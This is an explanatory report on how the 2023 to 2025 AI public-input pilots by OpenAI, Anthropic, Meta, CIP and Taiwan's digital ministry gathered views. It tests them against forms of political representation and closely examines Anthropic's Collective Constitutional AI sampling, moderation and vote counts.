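# What representation the 2023–2025 AI public input pilots provided

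## The four pilots and how they gathered public views

Between 2023 and 2025, three AI companies and a government ministry asked the public how AI systems should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid ten outside teams to try out democratic methods and later ran its own survey. Anthropic trained an experimental version of its model Claude on rules that about a thousand Americans helped write. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, convened online discussions in several countries, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held workshops and an online assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research and development lab that works on ways of governing new technology, worked on several of these exercises and called its own programme "alignment assemblies".

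In October 2023 the news site Democracy Technologies noted that the companies' efforts differed from an ordinary customer focus group because they used methods from deliberative democracy and let outside organisations run the process. None of the companies had promised to abide by the results.

### Why developers asked

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot will do when people disagree about the right answer. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) gives examples of such decisions, such as when a model may criticise a public figure and whether its default outlook should be that of the median person in the world, the user's country or the user's demographic group. It adds that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions".

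In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that making models more intelligent cannot by itself settle trade-offs between values, so an instruction such as "be helpful and safe" leaves the hard choices open. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to help, and counts it as a violation if the reply starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Choosing between these replies means deciding how far an assistant should judge its user.

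Anthropic's reason was its own influence over its model's values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledged that putting those values in writing had revealed its "outsized role" in choosing them, since its employees had written the text. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) made a broader case in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, arguing that market incentives among a few firms could not set a public vision for AI and that policy moves slowly.

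### How written rules reach a model

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The values involved are spread across thousands of separate choices. Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, trains a model on a set of written principles called a constitution. In the 2023 version, each principle took the form "choose the response that is more X". For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compared two possible answers and selected the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these selections to train a second model to score answers, then used the scores to train the chatbot.

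Anthropic's own constitution at that time had 58 principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, lists openness as one of the method's advantages, because outsiders can read and argue about a list of principles but not the private choices of paid raters. Anthropic has since replaced that list. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the January 2026 text moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, and that the company uses it to create training data as well as to rank responses.

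OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, a year after it launched its grants. Some rules are fixed, such as those against helping to build a bomb, while users and developers can change defaults such as tone. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The document describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but not the training methods that produce it, so a model's behaviour can lag behind the latest version.

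### How organisers chose participants

Organisers draw every sample from a sampling frame, which is a list or pool of people. Anthropic and Meta each used an opt-in panel as the frame, meaning a survey company's pool of people who have volunteered to answer questions, usually for a reward. A panel company can make its sample look more like the country by setting quotas, which means recruiting until it has a fixed number of, for example, women over 55 or people on low incomes.

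Weighting also brings a sample closer to the population, but after people have answered. Suppose women make up 50% of a population but only 40% of a sample. The analyst counts each woman's answers 1.25 times (0.50 divided by 0.40) and each man's 0.83 times (0.50 divided by 0.60). This may upset the balance on education, so the analyst adjusts for education next, returns to gender, and repeats the cycle until both match the population. Statisticians call this raking. For Meta's 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov raked its samples on age and gender together and on education, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Neither quotas nor weights correct directly for a trait they leave out, such as an interest in technology.

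In selection by lottery, organisers invite people at random from a list that covers as much of the population as possible, whether or not they have ever signed up for surveys. Most recipients ignore the invitation, so organisers usually select again among those who accept, to balance age, gender and region. *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes a March 2024 case in which the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers, received 1,760 valid responses and picked participants from among the respondents.

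### How organisers collected opinions

Polis is an online tool on which participants submit short statements and vote on one another's without talking to each other. Each person sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and reduces all the rows to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike lie close together. It then divides the map into clusters, called opinion groups.

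To pick statements for a constitution, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a Polis score called group-aware consensus. The score for a statement *s* multiplies together, for every opinion group *g*, the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If one group is twice the size of another, a statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller has the support of 73% of all participants, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64. A large group therefore cannot give a statement a high score through its size alone. AllOurIdeas, a related tool, shows participants two statements side by side, asks which one they prefer, and ranks all the statements by their wins and losses. It does not divide participants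 into groups.

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed Deliberative Polling in 1988 to find out what a population would think if it could learn about an issue and discuss it. Participants first fill in a questionnaire. They then receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, and agree on questions for a panel of experts. Afterward, they fill in the questionnaire again. A control group answers both questionnaires without any discussion, so that researchers can separate the effect of the event from other influences on opinion. Participants don't have to reach consensus on the proposals, and the method records their opinions before and after the event. In Stanford's online version, software runs the video meetings, manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet participants to speak, and intervenes when someone is uncivil.

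### The pilots

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI announced grants of $100,000 for each of ten teams to build a prototype of a "democratic process". It defined this as a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges views, deliberates and decides on an outcome by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. Teams could write their own question or choose one from a list, which included how far users should be able to personalise an assistant and when assistants may give medical, financial or legal advice. OpenAI cared more about the methods than the answers, and did not intend the results to bind it at that stage. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The winners built video discussion tools, platforms for crowds to audit AI models, and a chatbot that questioned people about scenarios and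 drew up "value cards" for them to review. OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. That research led to a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec.

Anthropic and CIP made one request of participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. The team turned the statements with the most agreement across groups into a "public constitution", then trained two small models, one on this text and one on Anthropic's own constitution, so that any difference between the models would come from the constitutions. Anthropic published the results on 17 October 2023 under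 the name Collective Constitutional AI.

Meta held forums on climate misinformation and on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality spaces, before it turned to AI. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on its first AI forum, a weekend of Deliberative Polling on 28 and 29 October 2023. The 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals. Some dealt with disclosure, such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, and others with whether users may have romantic relationships with one. Participants in each country met separately in their own language, so Chang and colleagues treat the event as four independent deliberations. Further forums followed in October 2024 and November 2025, both on AI agents. The 2023 event is Meta's second forum in the Stanford report but its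 third in the company's own list, so dates are the safer label.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five assemblies, including one that consulted people from the White House's Summit for Democracy and one for Creative Commons, the foundation behind a set of open copyright licences. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when "making AI safe for the public", and to rank the results on AllOurIdeas. OpenAI served as a "committed audience", which the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) defines as joining a roundtable with participants and considering and responding to the findings.

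Taiwan's digital ministry joined the programme in May 2023 and began with a Polis consultation in which 403 people voted. Organisers used their statements to set the topics for two workshops. National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in ‘Democratizing AI Futures’ Social Dialogue* (2023) dates the workshops to 26 August in Taipei and 2 September in Tainan. Together they drew 95 people, mostly volunteers from an ideas competition the ministry supported, along with invited experts. The larger assembly in March 2024 used Deliberative Polling and focused on how big online platforms should use AI against false information.

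| Pilot | Commissioner | Organiser | Dates | Countries | Participants | Question put | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs grants | OpenAI | Ten grant teams | May 2023 to January 2024 | Varied by team | Minimum of 500 per team | Each team's choice | Prototypes, code and reports |
| Model Spec survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | Published August 2025 | 19 | About 1,000 | Which of four answers is best? | Proposed changes to the Model Spec; public dataset |
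| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic | Anthropic and CIP | Published October 2023 | United States | 1,002 | "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" | Public constitution and a model trained on it |
| Community Forum 2023 | Meta | Stanford and Behavioural Insights Team | 28–29 October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide generative AI's dealings with users? | Opinions on 38 proposals, before and after |
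| Community Forum 2024 | Meta | Stanford | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should AI agents personalise their service and interact with users? | Opinions before and after |
| Community Forum 2025 (industry-wide) | Meta | Stanford | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where is the most value? | Opinions before and after |
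| Assembly on AI risks | Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI as audience | CIP | June 2023 | United States | 1,000 | What to make sure of in making AI safe | Ranking of 136 statements; six recommendations |
| Taiwan workshops | Ministry of Digital Affairs | National Chengchi University | August and September 2023 | Taiwan | 95 (403 on Polis) | How will generative AI affect society, and which policies would help? | Policy suggestions |
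| Taiwan online assembly | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford | 23 March 2024 | Taiwan | 447 | How should large platforms use AI to protect information integrity? | Opinions before and after |

The categories overlap. CIP includes the Anthropic project in its list of assemblies, and Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls Anthropic's training method "a promising starting point for an Alignment Assembly". OpenAI named CIP as a partner on public input in the announcement that launched the grants. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced its own partnership with CIP the same day (*The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization*, 2023). The Stanford lab that worked on Meta's forums also helped run Taiwan's 2024 assembly, using the same software.

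### What "representative" describes

The organisers used "represent" and "representative" to mean different things. Chang and colleagues describe a sample when they call the participants in Meta's 2023 forum highly representative of four national populations. *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, says that participants "represent the people" and provide a legitimate foundation for national governance. This is closer to a mandate, a right to speak or decide for others. Meta says it spends money on the forums because it is important to have products that "represent the people who use them". Here representation is a service, in which the company undertakes to build what its users would want.

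Resembling the public, holding a mandate from it and serving its interests are different kinds of representation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A lawyer can serve a client well without resembling the client. Members of a parliament hold a mandate even if they are richer and older than their voters, and they may still serve those voters badly. A thousand people whose ages and incomes match the census have no authority from anyone merely because of the match, and the company that assembled them can ignore what they say. A table of participants' demographics can support a claim that the sample resembles the public, but a claim of mandate requires some act by which the public gave it, and a claim of service requires a record of what the company did with the answers. For each pilot, the question is which of these it provided, and for whom.

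## Forms of representation and a test for each

The standard classification of these meanings comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who examined how people use the word in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin separates acting for people from standing for them, as Saward (2006) explains in *The Representative Claim*. A flag, for example, stands for a country without doing anything. Authorisation, accountability and substantive representation are ways of acting for people, and descriptive and symbolic representation are ways of standing for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* groups authorisation and accountability together as "formalistic" representation because both concern the institutional arrangements around a representative.

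Two further forms, representation of considered opinion and representation of perspectives, come from research on mini-publics. Mini-publics are small groups, chosen at random or to match a population, that learn about and discuss a public question.

### Resemblance

Descriptive representation means that a group stands for a larger one by resembling it in stated characteristics or opinions. A sample of a country has to resemble it in the respects that bear on the question, since no sample can match it in every respect. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults use a chatbot every day, and that 80% of these daily users and 30% of other adults want chatbots to give medical advice. Support in the whole country is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 45%. In a sample where daily users make up 60%, support is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. Such a sample could match the census on age, sex and region and still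 show majority support for something that most of the country doesn't want.

The test is whether the sample matches its constituency (the people it supposedly represents) on characteristics that predict opinion about the question. A table of ages and genders is enough only if they predict the answers.

A stronger check compares the opinions of people who took part with those of people who didn't. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes this check at the first Deliberative Poll, on crime, held in Manchester in 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected British voters, a response rate of 74%, and invited them to the event only at the end of the interview. The sample was close to official figures on age and sex, with 49% under 45, against 50% in the census, and 49% women, against 52%. Only 301 people came to Manchester, but all 869 had already answered the questions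 on crime, so the researchers could compare the views of those who came with those who stayed at home. An organiser who first meets participants when they sign up has no record of the opinions of people who declined.

### Considered opinion

James Fishkin complains that many of the opinions in ordinary polls are barely opinions. In *Nation in a Room*, he recalls that the researcher George Bishop asked Americans about a nonexistent law, the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and got opinions for and against it. Even a perfectly representative sample would not have prevented such answers.

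Considered-opinion representation, the aim of Deliberative Polling, means that a sample shows what its population would think after learning about and discussing an issue. Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022), in *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, add that this requires "good conditions", including accurate and balanced information and discussion with people who disagree. The sample therefore represents a hypothetical population that has learned about and discussed the issue. In a 2003 Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy, the share of participants who knew that foreign aid took up 1% of the federal budget or less rose from 19% to 64%. The majority view shifted from cutting foreign aid to increasing it. A newspaper that used this result to report that Americans wanted more foreign aid would have been wrong about the actual public at the time.

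Fishkin argues that decision-makers should care what a better-informed public would want because it gives legislators a third option. Besides following their constituents' wishes or their own judgment, they can do what constituents would support if they knew the facts. He reports that elected politicians have consistently told him they see this as part of their job. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who did not deliberate have no reason to defer to those who did.

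To pass the test for this form, a sample must resemble its constituency, and its members must have learned the main arguments on each side before their opinions are recorded. Knowledge questions can show whether they learned them. Before a weekend poll in Denmark on adopting the euro, supporters had picked up facts that favoured "yes" and opponents had picked up facts that favoured "no". By the end of the weekend, each camp had learned the other's facts. If the organisers had asked only about facts that favoured the euro, they could have mistaken one-sided persuasion for learning.

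Who wrote the briefing materials is also part of the evidence. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* raises the problem that if politicians shape people's preferences, those preferences cannot serve as an independent standard for judging them. The same problem applies equally to organisers. Fishkin's safeguard is to have opponents agree on the text. Before Australia's Deliberative Poll on becoming a republic, a committee that included both referendum campaigns went through 19 drafts.

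### Perspectives

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, argue that a forum should contain every relevant discourse, regardless of how many people hold it. A discourse is a shared set of concepts and assumptions through which people make sense of an issue. For example, one discourse on crime treats offenders as disturbed and leads to retribution, and another treats them as rational and leads to deterrence. A third looks to social causes and favours social policy, and a fourth sees offenders as cut off from society and favours restorative justice. People who hold different discourses can give the same answer to a survey question, so a tally of answers can hide their disagreement.

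Representation of perspectives is a somewhat looser idea. It requires the result to include the range of views in a population, whether or not the people who hold them are present in proportion. This can conflict with descriptive representation. If 4% of the public hold a view, a descriptive sample of 100 should contain about four people who hold it, and they may never win an argument or even get much time to speak. Dryzek and Niemeyer think proportion can do harm, because groups that start out leaning one way tend to become more extreme as they talk. They point out that the Catholic Church used to appoint a Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. An argument may be useful for testing a proposal even if nobody in the room believes it.

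Random selection can miss a minority view altogether. If a share *p* of the population holds the view, the chance that a random group of *n* people contains none of its holders is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of people hold a view, a randomly selected discussion group of 15 has about a 46% chance (0.95 to the power of 15) of including none of them. Among 300 participants, the chance is negligible. A large event split into groups of 15 will therefore almost certainly include people who hold the view, but nearly half of the groups will discuss the issue without them.

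Balancing the groups by age or income does not reliably solve this, since people with different social characteristics may share a discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest Q methodology instead. Each person ranks 35 to 60 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree", and a statistical procedure called factor analysis reduces the rankings to a few typical ones. Each person then gets a score for how closely their ranking matches each typical one. In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, the two people closest to a discourse that favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy were a student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. A recruiter filling quotas for age and occupation would have had no reason to group them together.

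The test is whether each main view in the constituency, including minority views, appears in the output in terms its holders would accept. Checking this requires a list of views from outside the forum, because the forum's records don't include views that were never raised there. Ordinary surveys have the same weakness, since respondents can choose only among the answers the designer thought of.

### Authorisation and accountability

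Authorisation means that people give someone the right to speak or decide for them before that person does so. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote the singer Bono, who said of the Africans he campaigned for, "They haven't asked me to represent them." His campaign might have been right about what they needed, but they had not authorised it.

Nadia Urbinati and Mark Warren (2008) use "citizen representatives" for ordinary people who speak for others on panels and juries without being elected. Their agreement to take part covers only themselves. The body that convenes them can give them a task, but a private company can give them only its own authority.

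The test is whether the people represented could have refused. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly proposed a new electoral system, which the province's voters could then reject in a referendum. Dryzek and Niemeyer offer a partial substitute for panels without a vote. Once researchers have found people who hold a discourse, they could ask them to choose their own spokesperson. The spokesperson would then have a mandate from the people consulted, but the rest of the public would still have had no say.

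Accountability means that the represented can afterwards demand an explanation from whoever acted for them, and can sanction or replace that person. A document passes this test if it names who can demand the explanation, who must give it and what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory. A promise to publish results meets only part of the test. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that discursive representatives face no sanction at the next election, and propose that these representatives at least explain any change of mind in terms that make sense to people who share their original discourse. An environmentalist who began by defending nature for its own sake and ended up talking only about its economic benefits would owe such an explanation. It is reasonable to ask this of a panel member, but nobody can remove one who ignores the request.

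### Service and acceptance

Pitkin preferred substantive representation, which she defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". This definition excludes both a kindly monarch who serves people's interests without listening to them and a politician who follows every swing in the polls even when this harms them. Pitkin allowed a representative to go against the wishes of the represented, provided that this did not become a habit and that the representative could justify it by their interests.

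The main test for a consultation is whether a different result would have changed the decision. Agreement between the participants and the company is weak evidence that it would have. If a company had already planned to label its chatbot as a machine, and a panel then voted for labels, the labels would have appeared anyway. Better evidence would be a dated statement of the company's earlier position, an advance commitment about what it would do with each possible result, or a list of rejected proposals with reasons. Even a clear effect doesn't show that the company acted in the interest of the people represented, which is the other half of Pitkin's definition, because it may adopt only suggestions that also suit its business.

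In symbolic representation, a group stands for the public because people accept that it does, whatever it does for them. Saward builds a wider theory on acceptance, in which representation consists of claims. In each claim, a maker presents a subject as standing for an object, and an audience may accept or reject the claim. When a company presents a panel as the voice of the public, the company is the maker, the panel is the subject and "the public" is the object. Saward distinguishes this object from the actual people, whom he calls the referent, because every claim depicts them selectively. At the 2005 British election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British as deeply worried about immigration, and in Saward's reading, voters did not see enough of themselves in that portrayal.

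Wilker observes in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation* that the audience in Saward's scheme can be the people supposedly represented, the whole constituency, or political decision-makers. A panel could therefore impress ministers and journalists while the public had never heard of it. Saward, in *Making Representations*, ties democratic legitimacy to acceptance by "an appropriate constituency under certain conditions". The test for symbolic representation should be at least as strict about who accepts the claim. It should require evidence, such as a survey, that members of the constituency know about the claim and accept it. Praise from the participants does not count, because they are a tiny part of the constituency and have had an experience that the rest have not.

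### Three familiar cases

An elected member of parliament, a criminal jury and an ordinary opinion poll all represent the public in some way, but each fails several of the tests.

| Form | Member of parliament | Criminal jury | Opinion poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Fails | Fails; twelve people are too few | Passes if the sample is good |
| Considered opinion | Fails | Fails; informed, but too few | Fails |
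| Perspectives | Fails alone; a parliament may do better | Fails; the verdict omits dissenting views | Passes only for views in the questionnaire |
| Authorisation | Passes | Passes only indirectly, through the law | Fails |
| Accountability | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Substantive | Depends on the member's record | Fails; jurors must not follow public opinion | Fails; a poll takes no decisions |
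| Symbolic | Usually passes | Usually passes | Depends on public trust in polls |

Of these, the jury is the most useful comparison for a citizen panel, because it has great power but provides little of what people usually mean by representation. Courts draw jurors at random from lists such as the electoral register. American law requires the pool of potential jurors to be a fair cross-section of the community but does not require this of the twelve who sit, and a random twelve will contain nobody from a 5% minority about 54% of the time. The public does not choose the jurors and cannot punish them for their verdict. A different verdict would change the outcome, so the jury has as much influence as any consultation could have. But it does not give the public substantive representation, because jurors must decide on the evidence, whatever the public would like.

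A poll represents the public by resembling it, while a member of parliament has the public's mandate. Saward notes that a member's claim to embody the constituency's interests is so familiar that people barely notice it as a claim, though a constituent may still dispute it. A company that convenes a panel has no such tradition to rely on, so it has to make its claim openly.

### Whose views should count

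All these tests require a constituency, meaning a defined group of people to be represented. A chatbot has at least three possible constituencies, and a sample that represents one may misrepresent the others.

A company can most easily justify consulting its users, who know the product and live with its faults. But a chatbot also affects people who never open it, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer uses one to sort applications. The citizens of one country are a convenient alternative, since a census describes them and a government can act in their name. But when a model is available in a hundred countries, choices made in one of them affect how it behaves in all of them. Salomons (2013), in *Representing Issue Based Publics*, notes that public participation exercises typically aim for demographic representation of a political jurisdiction, and quotes Urbinati and Warren's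 point that living in a territory is only one of the ways that decisions come to affect people.

The widest group that could be represented is everyone the decision affects. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) state the underlying principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They trace it to a Roman law maxim, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and note that many theorists now apply it to companies as well as governments.

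The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most rigorous defence in 2007, and *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi 2016) sets out the steps of his argument. If we try to include only the people a decision actually affects, we cannot know who they are until the decision is made, and the decision depends on who takes part. A company that is considering whether its chatbot should discuss elections might change its behaviour in Canada alone or in Brazil as well. If only Canadians take part, they may settle on a policy for Canada, and it will then seem that Brazilians had no stake in the decision. To avoid this circularity, we have to include everyone who might be affected by any of the available options. But somebody also chose the options, and people left out of that choice have the same complaint. Goodin concludes that anyone who might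 be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda should have a say, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. The only limit he finds convincing is to replace "possibly" affected with "probably" affected.

Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* explains why national borders once seemed a sensible limit. Neighbours were almost certain to deal with one another, often and on many matters, and the effects were deep. These features gave them a reason to decide things together. Distance was a rough guide to those features, but in Goodin's view it no longer is.

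In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song (2012) objects that Goodin's constituency would be too large and unstable for democracy to work. Democracy needs political equality, which requires real opportunities to influence decisions as well as a formal vote. It also needs enough solidarity that people listen to each other, give way on things they care about, and trust others to do the same next time. Song thinks a state can sustain these conditions but a worldwide electorate could not.

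This is a serious difficulty for a world parliament, but much less so for a consultation. Fung and Gray note that influence can take weaker forms than a vote, including a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on people outside the group that decides. A company can ask people in Lagos and Lima what they think of a rule without first creating a common political life for them. Song's objection is still a reason not to treat a worldwide survey as a small version of a worldwide democracy.

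Koenig-Archibugi argues that a principle that includes everybody can still rank consultations, since one may leave out fewer affected people than another. He adds that earlier decisions narrow who is affected by later ones. If a company has already decided, with wide participation, to offer a feature only in India, the remaining choices about it mainly affect people in India. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower version for states, which counts people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the authority and capacity to take. This gives a workable check for companies. The organisers should name their constituency, draw their sample from a list or pool that covers it, and give a reason for leaving out any group that the decision would foreseeably affect.

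### The shape of the argument

When an organiser claims that a consultation represented the public, the argument usually has the following form, whether or not anyone writes it out:

1. The participants resemble the constituency.
2. The process preserves their views.
3. The output states those views.
4. Therefore, the output represents the constituency.

The descriptive test applies to the first premise. That premise and the conclusion must also refer to the same constituency. A sample of American adults can't support a conclusion about "the public" if the public includes the chatbot's users in India.

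The second premise covers everything between recruitment and the final list of results. Participants who may only answer the organisers' questions cannot record their other concerns. The rule for selecting results matters just as much. Suppose a panel matches its country perfectly, and 60% of its members want a chatbot to discuss religion freely while 40% want it to decline. If the organisers keep only proposals with majority support, the output will contain one rule in favour of free discussion. That accurately states what most members wanted but omits the view of the other 40%, so the output fails the test for perspectives. In a deliberative event people are supposed to change their minds, so the process has to preserve the opinions they hold at the end, and the organisers have to show that balanced information and argument produced the change.

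A change in wording can make the third premise false. For example, participants might agree that a chatbot should "be careful with medical questions", and an editor might turn this into a rule that it must refuse to answer them. Checking the premise means comparing the original statements with the final text and asking the participants whether they still recognise their views in it.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows for descriptive representation. It also follows for considered opinion if the participants learned and deliberated under the right conditions. A claim of mandate or substantive representation needs further premises about people and decisions outside the panel, and improving the sample cannot establish those premises.

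## Whether Collective Constitutional AI represented the American public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the 75 principles from their consultation a "public constitution". The name fits only if the 1,002 participants resembled American adults, the voting and editing preserved the participants' views, and the final text states those views. CIP described the participants as "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) more cautiously describes a "roughly representative sample".

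### Who took part

Huang and colleagues recruited participants through PureSpectrum, a survey company, and balanced them on age, gender, income and geography. In the post announcing the results, they explain that they had also considered advertising on social media, approaching their own contacts, and starting from groups such as Black in AI, whose members would then recruit others. A balanced sample of adults was a better basis for a claim about the public than any of these. But the team could not balance the sample on race, because it was limited to the categories that PureSpectrum tracked. Race probably predicts some of the votes, such as those on whether an AI should "rectify historical injustices" and put marginalised communities first.

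The screening is the bigger problem. The team asked people which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and which subjects they had read news articles about in the past four months. It invited only those who chose generative AI or ChatGPT both times. In earlier trials without this filter, confused participants had sent in text such as "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". Attempts to explain the subject to participants had not helped.

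Huang and colleagues argue that the filter would not bias the sample too much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure includes many people the filter would have excluded. PRsay's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023) divides it into the 18% of adults who had heard a lot about ChatGPT and the 39% who had heard a little. Only 14% had used it. Someone who had heard a little about ChatGPT had not necessarily read an article about it and also brought it up with friends within the month. Interest may have grown by the July vote, but the eligible group was probably still well below 58%.

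The group was also unusual. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that people with higher incomes and more education were particularly likely to know about ChatGPT. According to Mezha.Media's report on the same survey, 41% of adults with no more than a high-school education had heard of it, compared with 79% of those with a postgraduate degree. The team did not balance its sample on education, so it did not correct for this difference. It balanced on income, but the poorer participants were still people who read and talked about AI.

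The filter is defensible because a survey of chatbot rules that included the 42% would have collected many of the empty opinions that James Fishkin complains of in ordinary polls. But excluding these people changes the constituency from American adults to American adults who follow AI news. The sample does not quite match that group either, because the team set its targets for age, gender, income and geography to match the whole adult population.

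### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants voted on rules for the chatbot and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. Under the instructions, they could stop after 40 votes. Huang and colleagues report 38,252 votes, "an average of 34 votes per person", but dividing that total by the 1,002 participants gives about 38.

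The participant counts are also inconsistent. The chart of opinion groups shows one group of 708 and another of 386, for a total of 1,094. Huang and colleagues say in their post that this chart shows the data before they removed invalid participants. If the total of 38,252 votes also dates from before the removal, an average of 34 votes per person would imply about 1,125 voters. Alternatively, someone may have mistakenly divided the votes by the 1,127 submitted statements, which also gives 34. The discrepancy does not affect the constitution, because the team removed the invalid participants before selecting the principles.

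Whichever average is right, a typical participant voted on only about one in seven or eight of the statements left after moderation. CIP moderated the 1,127 submissions using criteria that it and Anthropic had agreed in advance, and kept 275, or about 24%. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, statements too badly phrased to understand, and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible. Where it could, it reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

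Removing duplicate statements lost some emphasis but no opinions, and removing nonsense lost nothing. Removing irrelevant statements makes it harder to claim that the process preserved people's views. Moderators took out "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot at the time could not report anything. They also took out a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, because it concerned access to the product rather than the model's values. Both decisions make sense if the aim is to produce a text that can train a model, but they excluded what some participants said they wanted. The constitution can therefore represent opinions on how a chatbot should answer, but not on who should have one or what powers it should have.

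The organisers also wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on and show them what a suitable statement looked like. They tried to cover a range of views and included a few deliberately controversial statements, such as a call to protect free speech even when it is offensive. Seven of the 21 came from Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and only the earliest voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

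The team's published vote counts do not support this. The seeds received an average of 386 votes, while the average for all 275 statements was at most about 139. This is partly because seeds were available from the start and partly because of how Polis chooses which statements to show. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software favours new statements, statements with broad support, and statements that help to place people on the opinion map. A divisive seed can therefore keep appearing long after the first day. The seed about putting the common good above individual rights drew 953 votes.

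Nine of the 75 final principles carry over the wording of a seed, in some cases merged with similar statements from participants. Five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic cites one of them, about respecting "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", as an example of a public principle that resembles one of its own. They are similar because the organisers adapted the seed from the company's text and put it in front of participants. Voters approved it by a large majority, and nine principles out of 75 is a modest share. Still, people may agree with a rule that they would never have thought of proposing, and the constitution does not show whether participants proposed a principle or only agreed with it.

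### Agreement without discussion

Participants had a page of instructions and a list of frequently asked questions. They received no briefing with arguments for and against each rule, and they could not reply to one another. The exercise therefore fails the test for considered opinion. Huang and colleagues call it "an online deliberation process" in the 2023 post, but they are more careful in the later paper, where they list deliberation between participants among the improvements that "could also yield a more reflective public voice".

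Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects more generally to Polis. Connor argues that its developers have turned consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern a computer finds in their votes, and calls the results "illusions of consensus". Connor describes a civic association near Amsterdam that gave up on the tool after one experiment. The association's leader could see no substantive connection between the statements the software had picked out as points of consensus, and felt that he had nothing to take away as the group's view.

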